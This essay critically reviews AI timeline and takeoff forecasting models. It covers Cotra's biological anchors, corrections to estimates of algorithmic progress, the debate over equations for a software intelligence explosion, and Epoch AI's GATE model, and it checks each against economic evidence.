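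Hernandez and Brown thought their figure was probably too low for the most advanced AI. Their method can measure progress only after some system has reached the target, so it leaves out whatever made AlexNet possible. They suggested that new capabilities of this kind might be worth a factor of 100 or more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the biological anchors method, made a related objection. He argued that if algorithms had become only about 50 times more efficient since before deep learning, researchers could reproduce any result of 2021 with the old techniques and 50 times the computation, which he found hard to believe.

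### How firm the corrected rate is

The 3-fold rate is also an estimate, and a less direct one than Hernandez and Brown's. It relies heavily on work by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch, who collected data on language models that many developers trained over several years. They estimated how much performance improved each year for a given number of parameters and amount of data, and attributed this improvement to algorithms.

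Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers decide how much data and computation to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. Researchers can observe the data but only part of the algorithmic quality, so they may attribute the effect of one to the other. This is an identification problem, like estimating how coffee drinkers respond to price from sales that also depend on growers.

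Suppose that developers use four times as much data each year and that their algorithms become three times as good. Together, these changes bring as much progress as 12 times the data would with unchanged algorithms. Suppose also that a developer with ten times as much data as a rival in the same year has algorithms that are 1.8 times as good. A researcher who can't see the algorithms will attribute the whole gap between the two developers to the tenfold difference in data, although it would take an 18-fold difference in data alone to produce it. The researcher will therefore overestimate the effect of data and conclude that 7.3 times the data would explain the whole year's progress. Since data grew only 4-fold, the researcher will estimate that algorithms improved 1.8-fold, rather than 3-fold. If the developer with more data instead has algorithms that are 1.8 times worse, the same calculation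 gives an estimate of almost 7-fold.

So the direction of the bias depends on whether developers with better algorithms use more data or less. Whitfill gives an argument for each. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, in which case researchers will underestimate algorithmic progress. Or a company with better algorithms may already be ahead and see no need for more data, in which case researchers will overestimate it. In Whitfill's simulations, where true progress is 45 per cent a year, the estimate is 16.5 per cent when the correlation between data and hidden quality is 0.5, and 93 per cent when it is −0.5.

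Some evidence suggests that Epoch's estimate is too high. In controlled experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, the exponent for how much additional data helps is about 0.37. Ho and colleagues found about 0.04, which suggests that they attributed too little of the improvement to data and too much to algorithms. Whitfill estimates, as a first pass, that this would overstate the rate of algorithmic progress about ninefold. Taken literally, that would reduce the estimate from 3-fold a year to about 1.13-fold, slower than Cotra assumed. But Whitfill warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

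I would not take the ninefold figure at face value, and even if it were right, it would not bring back a date in the 2050s. AI has improved a great deal since 2020. If algorithms contributed less to this than Epoch thinks, then each order of magnitude of physical compute contributed more, and fewer orders of magnitude may remain. We can use AI's capabilities at a given time to constrain the rate of algorithmic progress and the remaining distance jointly, but not to estimate each separately.

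### A Lucas failure, a break or a bad measurement

The error about algorithmic progress was not a Lucas-type failure. No policy change explains progress going from 1.3-fold to 3-fold a year, and researchers were not responding to the forecast.

A structural break after 2020 fits the evidence only slightly better, because Cotra's rate already looked too low before then. Translation was improving about 4-fold a year between 2014 and 2017, and even the AlexNet figure was above 1.3. The most likely explanation is that Cotra measured the rate badly, taking it from an unsuitable task and then adjusting it in the wrong direction. The model then misses in the same direction every year until someone re-estimates it, as happens after a shift in an average.

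Growth could still slow, which would make the corrected forecasts too early. Epoch thinks training runs are unlikely to last much more than a year, so lengthening them will eventually stop adding to growth. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that physical compute will grow only 1.4-fold a year once funding stops rising, down from about 3.55-fold. At that rate, the roughly 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028 would take 22 years to repeat. Algorithmic progress might also slow if it depends on compute for experiments.

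The Lucas critique is more relevant to Davidson's "wake up" assumption. The investors in his model respond only to what AI can already do, while real investors also respond to what they expect it to do. Suppose a government announces that strict limits on training runs will start in three years. In Davidson's model, spending follows the same path until the limits arrive. Real companies might cancel data centres at once, or hurry to finish their largest runs before the deadline. GATE can represent these responses because its investors are forward-looking.

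This weakness did not cause the late dates, since spending rose about as fast as Cotra and Davidson expected. Takeoff also came only about four months earlier when Crox raised the growth of semiconductor spending after investors wake up from 19 to 40 per cent a year. The assumption is probably good enough for a user who wants a date, but it isn't for someone comparing policies that affect investment.

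### A sound structure or a fragile one

Alexander judges the record mostly favourably. Cotra bet that AI would keep improving as effective compute grew, and it did. Her strangest anchors hardly mattered, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. He says that correcting two inputs would have given a forecast that still looked prescient six years later, and that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have come very close. Davidson had also warned that his rate of software progress was conservative, and that a faster one would bring his dates forward by two to five years. Readers who doubted the rate could therefore estimate roughly how much his dates would change.

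Holden Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepted most of the criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method but still found it useful for setting bounds. It suits this purpose because training one enormous system with known methods is a brute-force route to transformative AI, and researchers may find a quicker one. On this view, a date in the 2050s was closer to a late limit than to a best guess. But Cotra's report also gave a median and probabilities for particular years, and many readers used those.

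The case against the model is that its answer depends heavily on inputs that nobody knows well. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* shows that the same equations can also give much later dates. In a forecasting tournament, superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other questions, estimated several of Cotra's inputs. With their estimates, her model gives a probability of about 35 per cent for transformative AI by 2070, which puts the median after that year. When asked directly, the median superforecaster gave a probability of 3.75 per cent. Sensible people could therefore get a median of about 2030, 2052 or later than 2070 from nearly the same equations.

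Cotra's probabilities did not reflect this. Alexander notes that her model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as what he now considers the current median. He quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who had argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for algorithmic efficiency and the price of computation. A range for algorithmic progress that included both the AlexNet and translation rates would have made early dates much more probable in the model.

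A naive benchmark would also have done better on effective compute. Hernandez and Brown estimated that it grew 7.5 million-fold for the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018, or about 14-fold a year. Extending that trend would have come much closer to 10.7-fold than the forecasts' 3.6-fold did. This would have been partly luck, because Epoch later found that the underlying figures for physical compute were too high. But naive forecasts often beat the large macroeconomic models in the same way.

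The benchmark can't supply a date, however, because it doesn't specify how much effective compute is enough. This requirement is the weakest part of the favourable reading. Researchers have checked the growth rates against data, but nobody has checked the requirement, and Crox had to lower it by almost four orders of magnitude to reach 2030. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, which describes work at Epoch, tentatively concludes that H can't be used in practice to estimate the requirement, because it is hard to measure and some training methods save a lot of computation. The corrected date's match with current expectations adds little support, since forecasters formed those expectations partly by watching the same trends.

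The record therefore supports using these models to track how fast the inputs to AI are growing and to see how much a change in one rate matters. It gives much less support to any particular date they forecast. Davidson's main addition remains almost untested, because the growth figures come from years when people still did nearly all AI research.

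## The software feedback equation: the same data, opposite conclusions

Davidson's main addition was the feedback from automation to AI research. Most takeoff models represent this feedback with one equation from Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth. Modellers use it to ask whether AI that does its own research would make progress accelerate without more chips or people, an outcome they call a software intelligence explosion. The answer depends on the form of the equation and on a few exponents, and existing data do little to determine either.

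### From Jones's equation to an explosion

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes Jones's equation as

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In takeoff models, A is the efficiency of AI software, so doubling A halves the computation needed for a given result. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant representing their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. If it is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β represents ideas getting harder to find. If it is 0.5, a fixed team's percentage growth in A falls by 29 per cent every time A doubles, so A grows at a steady percentage rate only if the number of researchers keeps rising.

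Now suppose that AI can do everything the researchers do. The amount of AI labour is the computation available to run it, C, multiplied by its efficiency, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Doubling efficiency now doubles the workforce too. The larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but new ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. If λ is greater than β, growth keeps accelerating even though C is fixed.

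For example, suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes eight months, roughly the pace if algorithms improve 3-fold a year. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to about ten years, at which point A becomes infinite and its graph has a vertical asymptote. With β = 0.7, each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer, and growth slows down for ever. The two paths separate gradually. The first thousandfold improvement takes about 5 years in the explosive case and 9 in the other, while a millionfold improvement takes about 7.5 years in the explosive case and 28 in the other.

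Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. Modellers expect something outside the equation to intervene first, perhaps after A has risen by many orders of magnitude.

Authors use the letter r for different quantities. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is 1.1 in the explosive example. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses it for the ratio λ/β, which is 1.2 in the same example. Both versions have a threshold of 1, so they are easy to confuse. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses r for the price of compute and writes φ for 1 − β. The most common meaning of r is the ratio λ/β, which economists call the return to research.

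### Estimating the return to research

When efficiency and research effort both grow at constant rates, Jones's equation implies that λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. In principle, two historical growth rates are therefore enough to predict whether automated research would lead to explosive growth.

Ho and Whitfill first measured research effort by the number of published papers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that this gives central estimates of returns between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI. They calculate that if returns stayed at that level and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months. But papers are a poor measure of effort, partly because researchers borrow ideas from other fields. Language models, for instance,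 use a design feature that came largely from computer vision.

Ho and Whitfill's other measure of research effort combines OpenAI's staff and its spending on compute. In continuously compounded rates, where 1.1 means roughly a tripling each year, compute grew by about 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. They give compute a weight of two-thirds, its approximate share of research spending, so effort grew by about 1.15 a year. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in effort gives a return to research of 0.96, just under the threshold.

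All these figures depend on the assumption that AI labour can substitute for every kind of research effort, including the computation used for experiments. If experimental compute is fixed and keeps its two-thirds weight, doubling AI labour raises research effort by only 26 per cent. The effective return falls to a third, so the same data give estimates of 0.4 to 0.6 instead of 1.2 to 1.9, and the feedback dies out.

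### Compute or experiments

The two-thirds calculation makes one particular assumption about how well labour can replace compute. More generally, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution between them, σ. The table shows how research effort changes when AI labour increases a thousandfold and research compute stays fixed, assuming the two start out equal and have equal weight.

| Elasticity σ | Research effort rises | Condition for an explosion |
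|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (and any value below 1) | 2-fold | β below 0, so ideas get easier to find |
| 1 | 32-fold | λ × labour's weight greater than β |
| 2 (and any value above 1) | 266-fold | λ greater than β |

With an elasticity below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find, in which case human researchers could have started one without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

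The estimate of σ is based on 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company uses much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, compute and employees are good substitutes. Headcounts came from a business database, compute prices from the rental cost of chips, and wages from financial statements where these existed and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements.

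The first specification uses research compute as the input and gives an elasticity of 2.58. The second uses the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, because results from small experiments may not hold for large models, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments. So if λ is greater than β, the first specification allows an explosion and the second rules it out.

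As a simplified example, suppose that compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, the largest training runs grow a thousandfold, and compute's share of research spending rises from a half to three-quarters. If an economist measures the research input as compute, it became cheaper and took a larger share of the budget, which implies an elasticity of about 1.5. Measuring it as near-frontier experiments instead implies an elasticity of about 0.76, because experiments became a hundred times more expensive and still took a larger share.

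Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which specification is right. They note that if the first were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed its estimate, but the estimate changed a great deal. This looks like evidence for the second specification, but the data can't test it fairly. They had no figures for research compute over time, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Training compute was therefore bound to predict research compute very well. The assumption also keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant from year to year, although the second specification is meant to estimate the effect of changes in that number.

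The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and to how compute prices are calculated. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, and another way of calculating compute prices lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold.

The first specification also assumes that better algorithms add AI researchers but do not reduce the computation each experiment needs. If algorithms that doubled the number of researchers also halved the computation per experiment, both inputs would double, and an explosion would require only that λ is greater than β, whatever the elasticity. In the second specification this benefit cancels out, because the same algorithms also make the largest training runs more powerful, and experiments have to scale with those runs.

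### Faster than exponential, but with no asymptote

Even if economists knew how labour and compute combine, they would still have to choose how progress depends on A. Jones's equation raises A to a power. With that form, growth stays faster than exponential only if the exponent is above 1, and any exponent above 1 leads to a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that with other forms, growth can stay faster than exponential without a vertical asymptote.

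| dA/dt is proportional to | How A grows | Vertical asymptote? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | As the square of time | No |
| A | Exponentially | No |
| A log A | As an exponential of an exponential | No |
| A^1.001 | Faster and faster up to a fixed date | Yes |
| A² | Faster and faster up to a fixed date | Yes |

The time until an asymptote is the sum of the times that each small increase in A takes, which is the integral of 1 ÷ (dA/dt). This total is finite if dA/dt = A² but infinite if dA/dt = A log A, so in the second case A grows at an ever-increasing rate but is finite on every date. Ord suggests that the second equation could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number because they learn a little from one another. He admits that this case is narrow and that harder ideas or duplicated work could easily rule it out.

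Suppose researchers find that a 1 per cent rise in A makes dA/dt rise by 1.1 per cent. An equation with A^1.1 fits this finding and has an asymptote. But an equation with A log A, which has no asymptote, also gives 1.1 when A is about 22,000, and its figure gradually falls towards 1 as A grows. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion with an asymptote. They are still some evidence, as is the direction in which the measured response has been changing.

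Ord also objects that these equations treat improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI system helps to build its successor, which has to be finished before it can help to build the next one. Ord calls the time for one such round the generation time. If dA/dt = A² and A starts at 1, continuous improvement makes A infinite after one unit of time. If improvement instead comes in rounds that each take one unit, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. It grows very quickly but is still finite after any finite number of rounds.

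An asymptote therefore requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Ord cites the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI taking over the work of doubling computer speeds. If the first doubling takes two years, the AI researchers then run twice as fast and finish the next in one year, the one after in six months, and so on. Speeds become infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, speeds are 16 times as high after three years and nine months and then rise 16-fold each year, which is very fast but only exponential.

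Such a floor seems likely. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more, though companies can improve a model after its main training run. Ord expects growth to accelerate while automation shortens each round, then become exponential at a much faster rate than before, and eventually level off. He does not find this reassuring, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

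Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, changes a different part of the equation. In Jones's version, enough researchers can make any amount of progress in an arbitrarily short time. Trammell points out that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to follow others. He adds a limit on how much research effort can be useful at once. The limit rises as tools for dividing and coordinating work improve. In his model, slow growth in algorithm quality relative to research effort would still rule out an explosion, but fast growth would no longer be enough to predict one, because the outcome also depends on how quickly the limit rises, which hardly anyone has studied.

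### Efficiency and capability

In the basic equation, enough copies of a mediocre AI researcher can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and divides AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work each unit of compute does on those tasks.

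His model requires both AI capability and efficiency to improve quickly. If capability stalls when AI can do 90 per cent of tasks, total research output can't exceed about 370 times what the human researchers would produce alone, even with unlimited AI labour, because people still have to do the remaining tasks. That limit uses Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for how easily one task can replace another. If efficiency stops improving instead, greater capability only spreads the same AI workforce over more tasks.

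Each part has its own return to research, and an explosion requires both returns to be above 1. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Both returns are above 1 in 49 per cent of his 200,000 random draws of the uncertain inputs. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence.

The capability estimate uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the research work that only people could do until then. This estimate comes from a curve fitted to just 15 tasks longer than four hours. Including tasks longer than one hour reduces the estimate to about 30 per cent, but with his other central values the capability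 return would still be about 1.4.

The efficiency estimate has much less room for error. Tadepalli combines four measures of how fast efficiency improves, in continuously compounded rates:

- 1.17 a year, from the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed test score
- 0.99, from the computation needed to train language models
- 0.92, from image recognition
- 0.09, from improvements to language models that help equally at every scale

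He gives half the weight to the first, which is closest to what his model needs, and a sixth to each of the others. The average is 0.92, and dividing it by the 0.86 growth rate of research staff gives a return of 1.07. Equal weights would give an average of 0.79 and a return of 0.92, below the threshold. His weights are reasonable, but other reasonable choices exist. Tadepalli draws a similar lesson from his simulations. In them, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent.

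His model also leaves out experimental compute, as he acknowledges, so the 49 per cent figure does not take into account the issue on which Whitfill and Wu's two specifications differed. A severe shortage of experiments could prevent an explosion even in draws that meet both of his conditions.

### An identification problem, and what might solve it

Like the large models that Sims criticised, the estimates of the software feedback rely on assumptions that the data can't test. Compute became cheaper, training runs grew and companies hired more people in the same few years. More years of the same trends would make each estimate more precise without showing which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu also used local wage levels as an outside influence on companies' choices, as an economist might use a frost to study coffee prices. The estimates were 2.77 and 0.13, as far apart as before, because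 the method doesn't address whether compute or experiments is the right input.

As with the macroeconomic models, this matters more for policy than for short-run forecasts. A limit on research compute would hold back automated research if labour and experiments are complements, but much less if they are substitutes.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to avoid choosing a form for the whole research process. Whitfill and Wu are among the coauthors, and the paper describes their earlier findings on substitution as inconclusive. The paper multiplies three responses: how strongly research effort improves algorithms, how strongly better algorithms raise AI capability, and how strongly greater capability adds to research effort. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. They roughly calculate that this requires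 each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, and is rising.

This approach needs fewer assumptions about how research works, but as a reduced form, it describes only the current strength of the feedback. The responses can change as experiments, data or human judgement become scarce. In a note for METR (2026), two of the coauthors call the calibration "very loose" and say that the link from AI capability to algorithmic progress is the most uncertain.

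Companies could supply some of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. They found no public data on the last of these. Such figures matter, for example, to Whitfill and Wu's estimates, which rely on a fixed ratio. For 2024, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute and final training runs only 10 per cent. Whitfill and Wu's estimated elasticities would be affected if the ratio changed over the years, though not by a constant error in it. Ord also wants companies to report their generation times, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring reports on AI research.

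Experiments could address the identification problem more directly. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets, which would not rise and fall with everything else at the company, and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, which would help show whether the right input is compute or near-frontier experiments. Trammell proposes having larger and larger groups of AI agents work on one research problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work.

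The main difficulty is scale. Only a few companies can afford to test an algorithm in the largest training runs. A trial with random budgets might vary compute per researcher by a factor of ten or a hundred, but Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands it employs today. An elasticity measured near today's ratio of compute to labour may not hold that far from it.

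## GATE: a takeoff model with forward-looking investors

The software feedback equation takes the supply of chips as given and doesn't explain the spending that pays for them. In Davidson's model, spending speeds up when AI passes a preset threshold. Epoch AI's *GATE* instead derives spending from a decision-maker who plans decades ahead and works out what AI will be worth. This makes it the takeoff model closest to those economists built after Lucas, such as DSGE models, in which households and firms respond to the future they expect.

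GATE has a single social planner instead of separate investors. The planner controls the whole world economy and tries to give a typical household the best possible consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how AI will develop.

### From spending to digital workers

GATE's first module turns spending into effective compute. Each year,

change in effective compute = growth from better software − 30 per cent wear + capacity of new chips × software efficiency

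Software improvements apply to every chip already installed, while hardware improvements apply only to chips bought later. Research spending drives both, through a version of Jones's equation. By default, software efficiency starts growing by 70 per cent a year. Doubling research spending makes growth about 10 per cent faster, and each doubling of efficiency makes it about 20 per cent slower.

Buying chips quickly costs more, because a chip factory takes about two years to build. With the default settings, adding 50% to existing capacity within a year costs 3.75 times the normal price. Adding 100% costs 10 times the normal price, compared with 1.5 times for ordinary buildings and machines. These adjustment costs are part of the core model and slow investment more than anything else in it.

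The second module uses effective compute to determine the share of tasks AI can do. This share starts at 10 per cent and stays there until effective training compute reaches about 10^30.6 operations. It then rises by about 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute, and reaches 100 per cent at 10^36.5. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 operations. Letting an AI system compute for longer on each task can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of up to about 300.

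Computation that isn't used for training runs "digital workers":

digital workers on a task = computation for running AI on it ÷ computation one worker needs

In GATE, one digital worker needs 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task and 10^24 for the hardest. The model starts with 10^28 operations a year for running AI, enough for only 10,000 digital workers on the hardest task even if AI could already do it.

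The third module is a standard growth model. By default,

output = constant × (combined labour tasks)^0.65 × capital^0.35

People and digital workers are perfect substitutes within an automated task, but the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of about 0.6. The tasks that only people can do therefore limit output. If digital workers were unlimited and capital stayed fixed, output could rise by at most the following factors.

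| Share of tasks automated | If displaced workers move to other tasks | If displaced workers stop working |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 50 per cent | 3.1 | 2 |
| 90 per cent | 45 | 10 |

When workers can move, going from 10 to 30 per cent automation raises the ceiling by about half. This is why growth in GATE can be very fast long before automation is complete. Some of the extra output then pays for more chips and research, which automate more tasks.

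### How the planner decides

Each year, the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides computation between training AI and running it. Each set of shares must add up to 1, so the planner has five free choices a year. The program usually reports 80 years but solves for 160, so that the end of the simulation doesn't distort the plan. It therefore has to find 800 numbers.

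GATE uses gradient descent, which starts with a guess and repeatedly changes all the numbers in the direction that makes the household better off. The household discounts future consumption by 5 per cent a year. It also gets less from an extra dollar as it grows richer. When its consumption has doubled, an extra dollar is worth about 37 per cent as much to it. Without these preferences, the planner would invest even more now so that the household could consume more later.

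Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) says that GATE has over forty parameters and calls its solver "some clunky variant of gradient descent". The solver can stop at a plan that isn't the best one, so Epoch also solves a simpler version with fewer choices and checks that the simpler version doesn't do better. In its user guide, Epoch advises anyone who gets a surprising result to change the parameters slightly and see whether the result jumps. A strange forecast can come from GATE's assumptions or from its solver, and ordinary users may struggle to tell which.

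### A quarter of the world's output

With the default settings, the planner immediately spends a large share of world output on AI. Epoch's launch post for *GATE* put the share at 20 per cent. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or about 24 per cent of world output. World output then grows by 23 per cent in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3 per cent a year. Annual growth can exceed 20 per cent when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks, but it doesn't exceed 30 per cent until AI has automated 50 to 70 per cent of them.

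The investment result is the easiest to check, because 2025 is over. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion over the eight years from 2025 to 2032. That averages about $1.3 trillion a year, or 3.63 per cent of US GDP. GATE's figure for 2025 alone is almost 20 times this average. The two figures may not cover the same spending, but no plausible difference in coverage would explain a gap that large.

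Growth in 2027 is still unknown, but the economy shows little sign of heading towards growth of 23 per cent. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's FRB/US model to estimate that the data-centre buildout had raised the level of US GDP by about 0.3 per cent in total by November 2026, or about 0.6 per cent including the stock market boom that accompanied it.

These numbers are a weaker test of GATE than they appear. Furman measured how AI spending adds to demand and left out productivity gains. In GATE, the planner always uses the economy's full capacity, so building a data centre takes resources from something else and raises output only later, through automation. In addition, the US effect is small mainly because most of the equipment is imported, whereas GATE models the whole world, which has no imports.

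Productivity is the more relevant measure, and AI's effects on it have also been small. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence for the Federal Reserve, mostly in June 2026, and concluded that AI had so far added little to productivity growth and that the recent pickup probably had causes older than generative AI. Furman sees some signs of a gain but calls them "debatable and not large".

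The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 US indicators that should rise in an AI-driven takeoff. For each, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019 and simulates the range of values to expect if the indicator had stayed at its 2010 level. A value above 80 per cent of the simulations counts as mild evidence of takeoff, and one above 95 per cent as strong evidence. In mid-2026, seven indicators were neutral, three gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence. Output growth was close to its historical average, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff".

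Even the two strong signals, the share of income that goes to owners of capital and the share of business assets that is software and research, are ambiguous. Both were already rising before the AI boom, and under the lab's method, an old trend that simply continues counts as evidence.

The tracker's reading for interest rates is more directly relevant to GATE because it reflects what people expect. People who think they will soon be much richer have little reason to save unless they earn a high return. With GATE's default preferences, a household wants a return of about 8 per cent if it expects its consumption to grow by 2 per cent a year, and 34 per cent if it expects growth of 20 per cent. The tracker uses yields on inflation-protected government bonds, which are only a rough guide to the return in GATE. These yields were not clearly outside their historical range, so bond investors do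 not seem to expect anything like GATE's default path.

### Too fast for economists, too slow for an AI researcher

Epoch itself considers 23 per cent growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely". In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed the model and put the chance of growth above 20 per cent that year at about one in a thousand. Benzell guessed that about a quarter of work can be done remotely. He argued that even if AI could do all of that work tomorrow, growth that fast would require companies to automate nearly all of it by 2027, before they had time to build robots for the rest.

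They also found that the online version offered no way to avoid a takeoff. With the most pessimistic settings it allowed, Benzell still got world growth of 10 per cent a year by 2030. This is a serious flaw in a tool for comparing scenarios, because a user who doubts that takeoff will happen can't enter that view and see what follows.

They also disliked the use of one elasticity for every pair of tasks, which treats trimming hedges and driving a bus as equally good substitutes for any other task. Benzell thought the few tasks that nothing else can replace would hold back the economy, and advised users to choose a lower elasticity. Potlogea and Ho report that even with much stronger bottlenecks, growth usually still accelerated greatly within five years. But they tested a lower elasticity for all tasks together, which differs from having a few indispensable tasks that stay hard to automate.

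Epoch AI also published two outside reviews. The economist Ben Golub recommended the paper for a leading journal and praised its separate treatment of software and hardware. He mainly criticized the model for keeping the elasticity constant. An AI system might begin as an assistant that makes experienced staff more valuable, and later replace or supervise them. Golub thought many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if the elasticity changed in this way.

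Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the model was too conservative. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he wrote that its assumptions were "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance". Even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than his median. He also noted that the model does not separately represent the computation used in research experiments, although he believed that companies spent more on experiments than on training.

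Potlogea and Ho take criticism from both directions as a reason to be moderately confident in fast growth. This inference is weak because the critics address different parts of the model. Greenblatt questions how quickly AI can improve AI, while Benzell and Fradkin question how quickly better AI raises GDP. AI could improve faster than GATE predicts while the economy grows more slowly. GATE can't represent this combination well because it ties the two together. According to Potlogea and Ho, software efficiency in GATE can rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grows at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000 per cent.

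### Three add-ons

Epoch built three optional additions to make the results less extreme. The first, an "R&D wedge", makes the planner underestimate the return to research, because companies don't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. The second makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. In the third, people whose tasks AI takes over never move to other work.

With all three switched on, world growth is 12 per cent when AI has automated 40 per cent of tasks, and it still passes 30 per cent at around full automation. The R&D wedge alone hardly changes investment in 2025. Adding uncertainty lowers it from 24 to about 15 per cent of world output, still more than ten times the projected buildout.

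The wedge probably has so little effect because it applies only to research. The planner still receives the full benefit of every chip, whereas competition may force a real AI company to pass much of that benefit on to its customers.

The uncertainty is also limited. In Epoch's test, the planner thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that automation will stop at 30 per cent of tasks, and finds out only on reaching that level. But the model requires full automation to be possible eventually, so the optimistic belief always turns out to be right. GATE therefore can't simulate a boom in which investors expect full automation, fail to get it and stop spending. FRB/US can at least simulate how such a bust would affect demand. Furman finds that if the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, the economy would lose roughly what it had gained, but faster.

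Potlogea and Ho worry that adding more bottlenecks would amount to forcing the model to give the answer they wanted. Macroeconomic forecasters faced the same problem with add factors.

### What foresight adds and what it assumes

GATE answers the part of the Lucas critique that concerns spending. If governments announced a future tax on AI chips, the planner would buy more chips before the tax and fewer after it, stopping the early purchases once the extra cost of rushing outweighed the tax saved. The model's user doesn't have to guess the size of the rush, because it follows from preferences and technology that the tax doesn't change.

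Other coefficients could still shift. GATE uses the same cost curve whatever anyone expects, but the cost of rushing depends on how many factories chipmakers have already built, and therefore on the demand they expected. If they had foreseen GATE's path, they would have started building years earlier, and doubling capacity might not cost ten times the normal price.

Foresight also makes the model more sensitive to guessed inputs. The estimate that full automation needs 10^36.5 operations comes from Cotra's biological anchors. In Davidson's model, an error in that estimate changes the date of automation but doesn't affect spending until investors recognize AI's potential. In GATE, it changes this year's spending, because the planner invests as if the estimate were certain.

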